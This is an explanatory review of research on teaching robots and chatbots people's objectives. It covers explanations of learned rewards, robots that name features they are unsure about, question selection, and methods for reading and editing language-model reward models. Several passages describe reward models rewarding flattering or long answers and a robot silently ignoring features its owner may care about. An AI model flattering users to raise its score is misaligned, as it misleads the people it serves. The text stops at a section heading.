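The full explanations did help people understand what the scouts believed. During the game, participants set four sliders to show how much they thought the scouts valued each goal. In the second half, people with full explanations were significantly more accurate than both other groups. People with brief explanations were more accurate than those with none, but only at the end. People with no explanations did not improve significantly over the game (p = 0.776), so watching what the scouts proposed was evidently not enough to learn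 what they valued. Trust in the scouts did not differ significantly between the groups, perhaps because the scouts always reached their destination and could not make a disastrous mistake.

People with full explanations understood the scouts better than those with brief explanations but didn't teach them significantly better, even though they played for almost ten minutes longer. Yuan and colleagues offer two possible reasons. People may have had no attention left for the extra detail after reading the map and messages from three scouts. Or the detail may not have helped because people could only accept or reject, and they may have needed just a rough understanding to choose the best reply.

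The second reason suggests an experiment in which commanders use the sliders to enter the true percentages. The sliders were already on the screen but had no effect on the scouts. With working sliders, commanders could have corrected the scouts in one step. The game rules this out to imitate situations in which people can't easily state their values to a machine.

The assigned percentages also make the game easier than real life. Participants could look up what they were supposed to want, while the owner of a coffee robot may never have thought about how much the laptop matters compared with a spill. And because the scouts started without favoring any objective, the experiment shows that explanations help people teach a new objective, but it didn't test whether they help people correct a wrong one that a robot has already learned with confidence.

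The results also call for caution because the researchers removed 13 participants as outliers, in addition to 19 who failed attention checks, and left it to future work to test whether better agreement led to better results in the task.

### Accepting or rejecting the explanation itself

People can also respond to the explanation instead of the plan. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) illustrates this with a self-driving car that has learned from examples in which the driver stops for a person walking dogs. None of the examples includes a dog on its own, and at least four reward functions fit them equally well.

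| What the reward favours stopping for | Person with dogs | Dog alone | Plastic bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians, ignoring dogs | Stops | May not stop | May not stop |
| Pedestrians with dogs | Stops | May not stop | May not stop |
| Pedestrians or dogs (the intended reward) | Stops | Stops | May not stop |
| Any object | Stops | Stops | Stops |

Suppose the car has learned the second reward. A tester could watch it stop for dog-walkers all day without seeing a fault, so the tester instead asks for an explanation of its reward in that familiar scene. *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2024), a later summary of the work, gives an example of such an explanation: 0.25 for the pedestrian, 0.15 for the dogs, 0.5 for the two together and 0.1 for other objects. The low number for dogs suggests that the car might not stop for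 a stray dog.

The tester rejects this explanation, and the car shows another, based on a different reward that also fits its examples, such as the third in the table. The tester picks the explanation closer to their own reasoning. The car then lowers the probability it assigns to rewards that would produce the worse explanation, selects the reward that is now most likely, and is tested again. This continues until the tester accepts its explanation in every test scene, and none of the scenes has to be staged with a real car and dog.

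If the reward is a weighted sum, the simplest explanation is the list of weights. Mahmud and colleagues prove that, in that case, a single correct explanation from the tester would be enough to determine the whole objective. But the tester would have to write down the right weights, and Booth and colleagues found that even people trained in reinforcement learning often choose the wrong numbers. It is more realistic to ask the tester to compare two explanations. If the pairs are random, each comparison rules out half of the remaining rewards on average, so seven would rule out more than 99%. Mahmud and colleagues acknowledge that real pairs may not be random.

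They tested the method in five small simulated worlds, including the one with dogs. The table shows the car's average score in the dog world when it followed each learned reward. In the last two rows, the explanations accompanied the same kind of feedback, 64 pairwise comparisons.

| What the car learned from | Average score |
|---|---|
| The true reward | −2.0 |
| Ranked examples of driving only | −4.2 |
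| Ranked examples and comparisons of explanations that show plus and minus signs | −2.0 |
| Ranked examples and comparisons of explanations that show only sizes | −15.6 |

More driving examples would not have solved the problem. For weighted sums, accuracy generally stopped improving at about 128 examples, because further examples from the same source still left out the unfamiliar situations. The comparisons supplied the missing information, provided that the explanations included positive or negative signs. Without signs, the car could learn that dogs mattered but not whether stopping for them was good or bad, and it did far worse than with no explanations.

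These results concern objectives, but a program gave all the feedback, and the study reports no human testers. The method assumes that the tester can tell good reasoning from bad, which Adebayo and colleagues' participants found difficult when nobody had told them what to look for. Those participants were judging classifiers, and a number beside the word "dogs" may be easier to judge than a heat map. Even so, a person would have to stay attentive through 64 comparisons, or through the 256 that Mahmud and colleagues used when the reward was a neural network. They plan to reduce the number of tests and to try explanations in ordinary language, which might let a tester ask directly what the car would do about a stray dog.

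## Does it help when the machine says what it is unsure about?

A robot can help its owner find a fault by identifying where it has little evidence and telling them. When the robot says it is unsure about the laptop, the owner only has to respond, rather than notice that a laptop weight of 0.05 is too low.

Merker and colleagues tested this idea in two studies from 2026. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (May), the robot named a feature and asked for new demonstrations. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (October), it named the feature and asked people to compare two routes.

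### Unimportant or merely neglected?

Both methods treat wide variation in a feature across demonstrations as a reason to ask about it. As in the coffee example, the robot can't tell from the variation alone whether the person doesn't care about the laptop, neglected it, or had few routes that could pass it.

The robot also has to know how much variation is normal, since some features vary little even when nobody is thinking about them. Merker and colleagues therefore simulated demonstrators who attended to every possible combination of features, and recorded how much each feature varied. The robot then follows these steps:

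1. Calculate the variance of each feature across the person's demonstrations.
2. Look up how likely that variance would be if the person had attended to the feature, and how likely if they had neglected it.
3. Combine these likelihoods for every possible set of neglected features, and pick the most probable set.
4. Name the features in that set, in a sentence such as "I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop".
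5. Ask for new demonstrations that focus on them.
6. Learn one set of weights from the old and new demonstrations, trusting each for different features.

Here is an illustration of the variance test with invented numbers for five demonstrations.

| Feature | Values | Variance | Likelihood if attended to | Likelihood if neglected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprightness | 0.90, 0.92, 0.89, 0.91, 0.88 | 0.00025 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
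| Distance from laptop | 0.2, 0.7, 0.4, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.085 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

If the person neglected only the laptop, the two variances together have a likelihood of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. That likelihood is 0.08 if they neglected neither feature, 0.06 if they neglected both and 0.01 if they neglected only uprightness. If all four possibilities were equally probable beforehand, the probability that they neglected only the laptop is 0.48/0.63, or about 76%.

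Multiplying the likelihoods treats the features as independent, which Merker and colleagues acknowledge is often untrue. The number of possible sets also doubles with each extra feature, and irrelevant features vary a lot. The researchers therefore had a language model assess whether a typical person would consider each feature necessary for the task, and dropped those it judged unnecessary. With an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker added to the table, the robot still did at least as well as one that asked about features at random.

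But with this filter, the robot decides part of the original question without asking its owner. Someone with an unusual reason to keep coffee away from the apple would never know that the robot had ignored the apple. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first name the features it is unsure about and ask whether they matter.

In the last step, the robot uses a separate β, or level of care, for each feature. For the original demonstrations, it sets β high for uprightness and low for the laptop. For the new ones it does the reverse, because it has just asked the person to think about the laptop. If the new routes still pass the laptop at all sorts of distances, the robot has some reason to conclude that the person doesn't mind.

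In simulation, this approach usually recovered the true objective with fewer new demonstrations than asking about random features did. But asking helped little when simulated demonstrators ignored height above the table, because their routes often had a good height anyway.

### Teaching the robot again

Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a real robot arm carrying a mug. The robot had already learned from a fixed set of demonstrations that neglected either its distance from people or its distance from the laptop. Each participant taught it in three conditions. In one, the robot only asked for demonstrations; in another, it first showed the route it would take; and in the third, it named the neglected feature.

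The researchers scored the routes the robot would choose afterwards, relative to the range of true rewards across the available routes. The score rose by 0.021 after an explanation, but fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after people watched the robot. The explanation did significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001), though a rise of about 2% of the range is small.

The robot also interpreted the demonstrations differently across the three conditions, using the special weighting only after an explanation, because only then did it have reason to assume what the person was focusing on. When the researchers removed the weighting, the score after an explanation fell by 0.017, much as it did in the other conditions. When they applied the weighting in all three conditions, the explanation condition still did slightly better, but the differences were no longer significant (p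 ≥ 0.183).

Most of the measured gain therefore came from the robot interpreting the demonstrations better, and there is little evidence that the demonstrations themselves improved. The explanation still helped, because it gave the robot a reason to interpret them that way. Without the explanation, a robot that assumed its owner was thinking about the laptop would sometimes be wrong.

In this experiment, the assumption seems to have worked fairly well even without an explanation. That may be because the researchers told everyone to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people, and reminded them before each condition. An owner who had forgotten about the laptop would probably forget it again, so an explanation might help them more than it helped these participants.

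The explanations did change how people taught. Participants overwhelmingly reported emphasising the feature the robot named. When they watched the robot instead, they often misidentified what it had got wrong. The explanations also led them to take less care over other features. When the robot asked about its distance from people, the spread in participants' distances from the laptop was more than three times as large as with no guidance.

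However, people interpreted the robot's request differently. Some took uncertainty about "distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance, and passed closer to the laptop than they had in the other conditions. Others kept as far away as they could. The average distance was 0.380, almost the same as the 0.378 with no guidance. A robot that assumes people are concentrating on the laptop could easily infer from the closer routes that the laptop matters less. Merker and colleagues suggest adding pictures of the intended behaviour.

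Workload did not differ significantly between conditions (p = 0.480). It was 25.6 out of 100 with an explanation, 28.1 with no guidance and 28.3 after watching the robot. People had to push the same arm along much the same path in every condition, so there was little physical effort to save.

There was no clear favourite either. Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot and two preferred no guidance. Those who liked watching said it gave them a concrete way to fix problems, while those who liked the explanation said it showed them where to direct their effort. A robot could easily offer both, but the study didn't test them together.

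### Choosing a question worth asking

When a robot asks for more demonstrations, the person has to repeat a task they have already struggled with. Comparing two routes is easier, if the robot chooses a good pair.

One popular rule was to pick the pair whose answer would rule out the most possible weights. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) showed that this rule can pick questions that are hard for people to answer. Suppose a robot knows only that its owner's preferred speed lies between 0 and 10 metres per second. Under the rule, it would ask the owner to choose between 4.9 and 5.1, because the answer would halve the possibilities, but the two speeds look the same to a person. Bıyık and colleagues also proved that showing the same route twice counts as a perfect question under this rule.

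Their alternative takes the person's own uncertainty into account:

information gain = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's expected uncertainty when answering

Both are measured in bits. In the example below, the coffee robot assigns equal probability to two pairs of owner's weights for uprightness and laptop distance, (0.6, 0.4) and (0.95, 0.05). The choice formula, with β set at 10 as before, gives the probability of each answer.

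| The two routes | Robot's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same route twice | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| One clearly better on both features | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Routes A and B | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| Uprightness 0.9 and distance 0.1, or uprightness 0.7 and distance 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.39 |

The robot can't predict which of two identical routes its owner will pick, but only because the owner would be guessing. It can predict the answer to the second question, so asking would teach it nothing. The last question is the best because the two possible owners would give different answers and neither would find the choice very hard.

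Bıyık and colleagues tested their rule with 15 people in simulated tasks and 12 people with a real robot. Participants found its questions significantly easier than the older rule's. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from the new rule's questions. The rule can also determine when the robot should stop asking, if someone sets a penalty for each question.

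*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) combined comparisons of this kind with demonstrations. The robot forms its first beliefs from demonstrations and then refines them by asking questions, so it also inherits the faults of the demonstrations. If they lead it to give the laptop little weight, it expects to learn little from asking about the laptop, and its early questions go towards correcting an error it hasn't detected.

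In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues correct the robot's beliefs before it asks anything. They use the variance test and the language model to sort the features into three groups.

| Feature group | Example | Belief before the first question |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | Uprightness | Whatever the demonstrations taught |
| Neglected | Distance from laptop | No weight is favoured over another |
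| Irrelevant | Distance from apple | The weight is probably close to zero |

For irrelevant features, the strength of the belief depends on how consistently the language model rejects the feature across ten queries. The robot then chooses questions by information gain, as usual. Most of its uncertainty is now about the laptop, so it needs no special instruction to ask about it.

The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it. It then interprets their answer as a judgement about that feature alone.

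### When a narrow focus holds learning back

Merker and colleagues first tried this with simulated people. The robot carried a coffee cup in one scene and a sharp utensil near a stove in another, and the demonstrations neglected one or two of the four relevant features. Averaged over all 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, correcting the robot's beliefs raised its score by 13.0% over the standard method after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

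Correcting only the beliefs about irrelevant features also helped, but less, so much of the improvement came from discarding what the robot had wrongly learned from the demonstrations about the features they neglected.

All of these gains came without explanations. When the robot also directed the simulated person's attention to a single neglected feature, it learned quickly from the first few questions, but its score then peaked and declined. From the answers, the robot learned more and more about the laptop but nothing about how to balance it against the other features. The weights share a limited total, so as the laptop's weight grew, the others shrank.

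Suppose the coffee robot's weights drift in this way to 0.2 for uprightness and 0.8 for the laptop. It would prefer a route with an uprightness of 0.5 and a laptop distance of 1 to route B, by 0.90 to 0.72. Its owner, whose true weights are 0.6 and 0.4, prefers route B by 0.76 to 0.70. The robot, which used to ignore the laptop, would tilt the cup more than its owner wants to keep away from it.

The obvious remedy is to widen the person's focus once the robot has learned enough about the neglected feature. Merker and colleagues leave this for later work because nobody knows when to widen the focus or whether changing instructions midway would confuse people.

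The researchers also ran some of the learned routes on a real robot arm carrying a knife through a kitchen. When the demonstrations had not accounted for a cat on the counter, the standard method's highest-rated routes took the knife much closer to the cat than the routes learned from corrected beliefs did.

In the same kitchen, the robot had a fault that questions about weights could not fix. It measured its distance from the centre of the stove, so even if the owner answered every question correctly, the arm could pass too close to the edge while the robot recorded a comfortable distance.

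### Comparing routes on a screen

Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to compare simulated routes for the coffee task. Each participant tried all four combinations of standard or corrected beliefs, with or without an explanation. In each combination, they answered ten questions for a robot whose demonstrations had neglected the laptop and ten for one whose demonstrations had neglected a person.

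Correcting the beliefs improved learning significantly, and so did the explanation. Neither was clearly better than the other (p = 0.976), and using both produced a larger gain than the two separate gains combined. The table shows how people experienced each version.

| Robot's starting beliefs | Explanation | Workload out of 100 | Average preference rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 24.7 | 2.75 |
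| Corrected | No | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Standard | Yes | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Corrected | Yes | 17.2 | 2.08 |

The explanation significantly reduced workload. People found the questions easier to answer and better understood what each one was for. Sanneman found that more complete explanations tend to increase workload, but this one named a single feature, so people knew what they could ignore.

The explanations also ranked higher, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.231). One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features for themselves. Their complaints fit the simulations, in which focusing on one feature gave the robot no information about how to balance it against the others.

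As in the demonstration study, an explanation can affect learning by changing what people look at and how the robot interprets their answers. Merker and colleagues separated these two effects for demonstrations but do not report doing so for questions, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from people answering differently.

Physical demand averaged 3.8 when people compared routes with an explanation and 31.7 when they guided the arm with one. Overall workload was also lower for comparing routes, at 17.4 against 24.2, but this difference was not significant. Different people did each kind of teaching, and those comparing routes sat at a screen, so their lower physical demand is not surprising. It is still an advantage for an owner who finds a robot arm heavy or awkward to move.

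### Questions that show what the robot has learned

A robot's questions can also suggest to people what it has learned, even without an explanation. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) gives the example of a robot putting away dishes. It has learned where to stack them but not how high to carry them. The most informative question might compare a low route that stacks the dishes with a high route that doesn't. Someone watching would reasonably think that the robot still didn't know where the dishes go.

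Habibian and colleagues assume that people expect the options a robot shows them to resemble what it has learned. If both routes end with the robot stacking the dishes, the viewer infers that it knows where to put them. If the robot carries the dishes at a different height on each route, the viewer infers that it is unsure about height.

A question designed only to reveal the robot's knowledge could be useless to the robot. Both routes might stack the dishes correctly, with one starting low and ending high and the other doing the opposite. This makes the uncertainty about height clear, but the average height is the same in both, so the robot learns nothing from the answer. Habibian and colleagues therefore choose the question with the highest value of

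information gain + λ × viewer's belief in what the robot has actually learned

where λ (lambda) sets how much the robot cares about being understood. For the dishes, this might produce one route that stays low throughout and another that starts high, with both ending in a correct stack. As the robot learns more, there is less information left to gain, so its questions gradually turn into displays of what it knows.

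In an online survey, 50 people watched a robot's questions, which were designed only to reveal what it knew, and correctly identified which features it was unsure about. Ten other people then taught a real robot. They were about equally satisfied with what it learned from questions designed only to inform the robot and from questions designed also to reveal what it knew (p = 0.233), but they found the second kind easier and more revealing.

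Ten more people took part in two tests of whether this understanding was useful. In one, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. People who answered the combined questions noticed this. When the questions were purely informative, they were unsure about everything, including what the robot had learned.

In the other test, people could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready. It was usually ready after two to four questions. With purely informative questions, participants never felt confident enough to stop and answered all 12. With the combined questions, they stopped after about six. The groups were tiny, but stopping sooner is a practical benefit. Merker and colleagues did not measure it, since their participants always answered a fixed number of questions.

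Some participants didn't know which feature to prioritise when one route had the right height and the other had the right stacking. Naming a feature, as Merker and colleagues' robot does, would settle this, and showing two routes that differed mainly in that feature would reinforce the robot's statement. The two methods look easy to combine, although the robot would sometimes need to ask about both features at once to learn how people weigh them against each other.

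### Putting the uncertainty where people can see or feel it

A robot can also be unsure about one stage of a task rather than one feature. In a case study from *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023), 12 people taught a robot arm to fit the legs of a chair. The robot trained several neural networks on the same corrections and treated a movement as uncertain if the networks' outputs for it differed, a method that requires no list of named features.

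In one condition, people only watched the arm. In another, a screen showed the points the arm planned to reach, in green where it was confident and red where it was not. In the third, a headset overlaid those points on the room, and a wristband squeezed when the arm approached an uncertain one.

People who only watched the robot misread which leg it was reaching for in 35% of trials, so they corrected the wrong part of the task. With either display, people never made this mistake, and the robot placed the legs more accurately afterwards. The headset and wristband produced the smallest errors. But both displays showed where the arm was going as well as how sure the robot was, and the first alone would have been enough to prevent the mix-up. The study is therefore good evidence for showing people the plan, but we can't tell from it how much the uncertainty signal added.

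*Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot Arms to Communicate Learning* (2022) compared three ways of presenting the same signal of a robot arm's uncertainty, as a percentage on a screen, through an inflatable pad on the table or through an inflatable sleeve around the arm. Ten people guided the arm through a task while receiving the signal, then retaught only the part where they thought it needed help. With the sleeve, they spent less time reteaching and the robot's uncertainty fell the most.

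This fits Sanneman and colleagues' experiment with the colour chart, in which people had to carry information from one place to another. Someone holding the sleeve feels the uncertainty as it arises, without looking away from the arm. However, every participant in the sleeve study received some signal, so the study doesn't show how they would have done without one. It also measured success by the robot's confidence, which could rise after a bad lesson as well as a good one.

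### If the robot is unsure about the wrong thing

In both of Merker and colleagues' user studies, the researchers told the robot which feature the demonstrations neglected, so it always named the right one. A household robot would have to rely on the variance test, which can fail in two ways.

The robot might flag a feature that the owner had taught well. In Merker and colleagues' simulations, this made the robot discard good information and perform worse until the answers to its questions replaced that information. The owner would have to answer some unnecessary questions, but the robot could recover.

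Missing a neglected feature could be worse. Suppose the robot is wrongly confident about the laptop and tells its owner to focus on height above the table. The owner may still pick a route because it stays away from the laptop. The robot would assume they were thinking only of height, so it would learn the wrong lesson about height and nothing about the laptop. Explanations make this error more likely, because without one the robot would at least consider that the laptop influenced the choice.

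The robot also can't report uncertainty about something it doesn't measure. Bobu and colleagues' robot had no feature for distance from a person's body, so the variance test would never have flagged that distance. An owner told that the robot is unsure about the laptop might even assume it handles everything else correctly.

The experiments also left out the step in which an owner realises what they forgot. No participant corrected their own teaching, because the original demonstrations came from elsewhere. In the comparison study, a single simulated demonstrator provided them, so every participant worked with a robot that had the same errors. In both studies, the researchers set the objectives, told participants what they were, and scored the robot against them. Participants in the comparison study also saw three examples of good routes. The results show that people can pass on an objective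 they have just heard, as in Yuan and colleagues' game with the scouts, and that the robot learns it faster if it indicates what information it needs.

Each study had only 12 participants, so larger samples would help, but varying the robot's errors might be more informative. In a harder test, people would give their own demonstrations, the robot would make its own diagnosis, and the researchers would check whether people objected when it asked about the wrong feature. Merker and colleagues suggest updating the diagnosis as answers arrive. This could catch a missed laptop only if the robot kept considering the laptop as an explanation for the person's choices, even after asking them to think about something else.

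## Can the preferences behind a language model be read and edited in words?

Merker and colleagues' robot could ask about the laptop because engineers had given it a short list of features. A chatbot's reward model has no such list. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by replacing the part that predicts the next word with a part that outputs a single score. Human annotators compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and training adjusts the network until its scores, put through the choice formula from the coffee example, predict the annotators' choices.

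With β set at 1, people should prefer an answer that scores 2 over an answer that scores 1 about 73% of the time. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

The score comes without reasons. An answer may have received a 2 because it was correct, long or flattering, and the chatbot will learn to give more answers with whichever quality raised the score.

The annotators' choices don't reveal their reasons either. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. People would guess that the student likes small classes, not names near the start of the alphabet. But the standard formula treats every difference between two options as an equally plausible reason, and two chatbot answers can differ in thousands of ways.

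Several research groups have tried to put the reasons into words. Most of their tools suit a developer who is checking data or a model, but Wojtowicz and colleagues built theirs for the person whose preferences the model is learning.

### Turning choices into principles

In a training method called constitutional AI, a language model judges answers by a written list of principles, the "constitution". Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, work backwards from the judgements to the list:

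1. Show a language model one comparison and the choice somebody made, and prompt it for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Repeat for the other comparisons.
2. Group similar principles and keep one from each group at random.
3. Apply each principle to every comparison. The language model votes for the first answer, the second answer or "not relevant".
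4. Discard principles that don't help to reproduce the choices, and those that are relevant to fewer than 10% of the comparisons.
5. Rank the rest by right votes minus wrong votes, and keep the top few.

A language model then uses the finished constitution to judge comparisons it has not seen. Agreement is the percentage of its judgements that match the original choices.

High agreement can be misleading, because language models already share many common preferences. On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons, GPT-4o agreed with most human choices without a constitution. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed every choice. GPT-4o agreed with only 27% of the reversed choices without a constitution. With a constitution derived from 65 of them, it agreed with 66% of another 65. When they used the whole dataset, half to derive the constitution and half to test it, the constitution raised agreement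 from 34% to 61%. The principles therefore gave the model information it didn't already have.

However, GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance when given the same constitutions. Anthropic's Claude models followed the best constitutions more successfully, but still lost some accuracy.

### A list of principles can support opposite choices

Suppose a constitution has three principles, and they disagree about answers A and B (invented numbers again).

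| Principle | Past choices it got right, where relevant | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer the more accurate answer | 70% | B |
| Prefer the shorter answer | 60% | A |
| Prefer the friendlier answer | 55% | A |

A majority vote gives A, but following the most reliable principle gives B. The list doesn't specify which rule to use, so a reader can't tell which answer the system will favour.

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of applying a constitution, using three datasets and six language models. When a language model read the constitution and chose directly, its choices matched a majority vote over the same principles only 73.4% of the time.

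They also tried to improve the principles with a method called ICAI+, which drops weak candidates early and has a language model rewrite borderline ones after showing it examples where each one succeeds and fails. This raised the match to 78.4%. The table shows how often each way of combining the principles reproduced people's choices on new comparisons, where guessing would score 50%.

| How the principles are combined | Original principles | Refined principles |
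|---|---|---|
| A language model decides | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Most reliable relevant principle | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With the original principles, the language model did best. Clifford and colleagues argue that it could compensate for vague wording and fill gaps from its own background preferences, in which case some of its accuracy comes from the model rather than the constitution. Refining the principles nearly closed the gap between the language model and majority voting, which anyone can check by counting.

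The decision trees did worst, partly because trees are an inefficient way to represent counting. Clifford and colleagues prove that the number of end points a tree needs to reproduce a majority vote grows exponentially with the number of principles. With 31 principles, a tree needs at least 32,768 end points, far more than the readable reward trees described earlier have.

Models also interpret the same principle differently. When two different models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 72% of the time. Some of the disagreement is noise, since one model agreed with itself 80.5% of the time across repeated runs. Refinement hardly changed how often the models agreed. Different models also derived different constitutions from the same data, and these reproduced the choices about equally well, so a developer who has one of these lists can't conclude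 that it contains the annotators' real reasons.

If a developer deletes "prefer the longer answer" from a constitution that a language model interprets, the model may still favour long answers because of an existing bias. Under a majority vote, deleting a principle removes exactly one vote from each comparison where it applied, so the developer could list every choice that would change. Findeis and colleagues suggest that individual users could have personal constitutions too, and a majority vote would have the same advantage for them. But both papers judge constitutions mainly by how well they reproduce existing choices, which doesn't show whether an edit would do what its author meant.

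### What a dataset can teach, and what it does teach

Inverse Constitutional AI gets its candidate principles by having a language model guess why people chose as they did. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from the differences between the answers. It distinguishes the preferences a dataset could reveal from those the choices do reveal. If both answers in every pair take a secular view, for instance, the choices can't show whether people prefer secular or traditional values, however many people take part.

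Their method relies on a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that takes a long list of numbers and describes it using just a few features from a larger set. It learns the features by trying to rebuild the original numbers from this short description. Movva and colleagues applied it as follows:

1. Convert each answer to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's list from the other's.
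2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences, with 32 features in all and about four in use for any one pair.
3. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strong, and prompt it to describe what distinguishes the answers.
4. Check the description by having another language model apply it to up to 300 other pairs. Discard the feature if the results don't match.
5. Estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

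Across seven datasets, the features captured on average 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. In one dataset, annotators had explained their choices in writing. A language model compared these explanations with the features and matched 60.4% of them to at least one feature in use for that pair, against 33.3% for four features picked at random from those not in use.

The table lists some of the preferences Movva and colleagues found. LMArena is a public website where people vote between chatbots, and the other datasets come from paid annotators or Reddit votes.

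| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in its chance of being preferred, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
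| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

Developers often mix such datasets, and the table suggests they should check what each one teaches before combining them. HH-RLHF teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, while LMArena teaches it not to refuse.

The last row is accurate, but it could easily mislead a developer who read nothing else. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked. The annotators were not hostile to the environment, since 75% of them described themselves as politically in the centre or on the left. A reward model might still learn to mark sustainability down everywhere, including in answers to people who want to know about it.

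### Removing an unwanted preference from the data

Movva and colleagues then tried to correct LMArena's preference against refusals. They swapped the preferred and rejected labels on up to 1,000 of the comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest. In these, one answer typically turned down a harmful request and the other complied. A reward model trained on the original data chose the right answer in 8.9% of safety questions on a standard benchmark, below the 25% expected from guessing. After training on the relabelled data instead, it got 46.2%. Its performance on everything else, including maths and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error.

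This is good evidence that a readable description can lead to a targeted repair, although the repaired model still got most of the safety questions wrong. Swapping labels also teaches the opposite preference instead of only removing the original, so a developer who did this would want to check separately whether the model had started to favour refusing harmless requests.

The same approach can adjust a model to one person without personalising how it handles sensitive matters. In the Community Alignment data, people disagreed most about whether answers should use paragraphs or bullet points. Most preferred bullet points, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. They learned a separate weight for each annotator on this feature only and kept everything else, including politics, the same for everyone. With 16 conversations per person, predictions improved slightly, by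 about 1.1 points on a 100-point scale. The developer still decides which features are safe to personalise, and the annotators never saw their own weights.

### Reward models with named parts

Editing the data means retraining the model. A developer could make changes faster if the reward model itself had labelled weights, like the coffee robot's.

An earlier post on the forum LessWrong, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, used sparse autoencoders to find which features raised or lowered the score of a finished reward model. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the autoencoder into the reward model instead. Their design, SARM, keeps the first half of a language model, passes its output through a sparse autoencoder, and computes

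reward = w1·z1 + w2·z2 + … 

where each z is the strength of one feature in the answer and each w is its weight. This is the coffee robot's formula with far more terms. The version based on an 8-billion-parameter model has about 65,000 features, of which 192 can be active for any one answer. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions after seeing texts that activate each feature. One feature, labelled "ethical considerations", has a positive weight, and another, labelled "harmful actions and advice", has a negative one.

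To test editing, Zhang and colleagues picked the feature most closely linked to safe answers and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores for good answers to safety questions rose, while scores for all other answers, taken together, barely changed. Part of this follows from the formula, because changing a feature's weight can't change the score of any answer in which that feature is inactive.

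The risk is that changing a feature's weight also affects answers where the feature is active for some other reason. In the examples Zhang and colleagues print, the "ethical considerations" feature responds to advice about not asking for sensitive information by email, but also to "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A developer who raised its weight to encourage ethical answers might get more polite closing lines. The feature labelled "derogatory and offensive" responds to a mild joke about an American, a Briton and a German in a bar. Zhang and colleagues tested only one feature, and average scores could hide such side effects.

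Readable weights don't seem to reduce accuracy much, at least at the larger size. Across all categories of the benchmark that Movva and colleagues used, the largest SARM scored 73.6, while Skywork-Llama, an ordinary reward model with more parameters, scored 71.8. On the safety questions alone, the SARM scored 91.3 and Skywork-Llama scored 94.2. Two smaller SARMs scored only 62.5 and 64.2 overall, but it is hard to say how much of that drop comes from the design without ordinary models of the same size for comparison.

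*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) aims mainly to reduce the resources that reward models need instead. It leaves the language model unchanged and selects 256 directions in the model's internal numbers, half linked to features more common in preferred answers and half to features more common in rejected ones. A small network turns an answer's position along these directions into a score. Training adjusts less than 1% as many parameters as it does for an ordinary reward model.

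| What the small network receives | Safety data | Adversarial prompts | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the model's internal numbers | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| The 256 selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Directions chosen at random | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |

The selected directions are almost as accurate as the full set. But random directions, which have no meaning to a reader, score within three points of them, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the named features are responsible for it. SparseRM is also harder to edit than SARM. Its small network mixes its inputs, so no single weight controls, for example, the feature Liu and colleagues list as "joking, kidding, pranks, fooling". Their experiments cover accuracy and training, not editing by hand.

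Both designs are tools for developers. A chatbot's user has no access to the weights and, even with access, would struggle to choose among thousands of features.

### Showing people what the model has inferred

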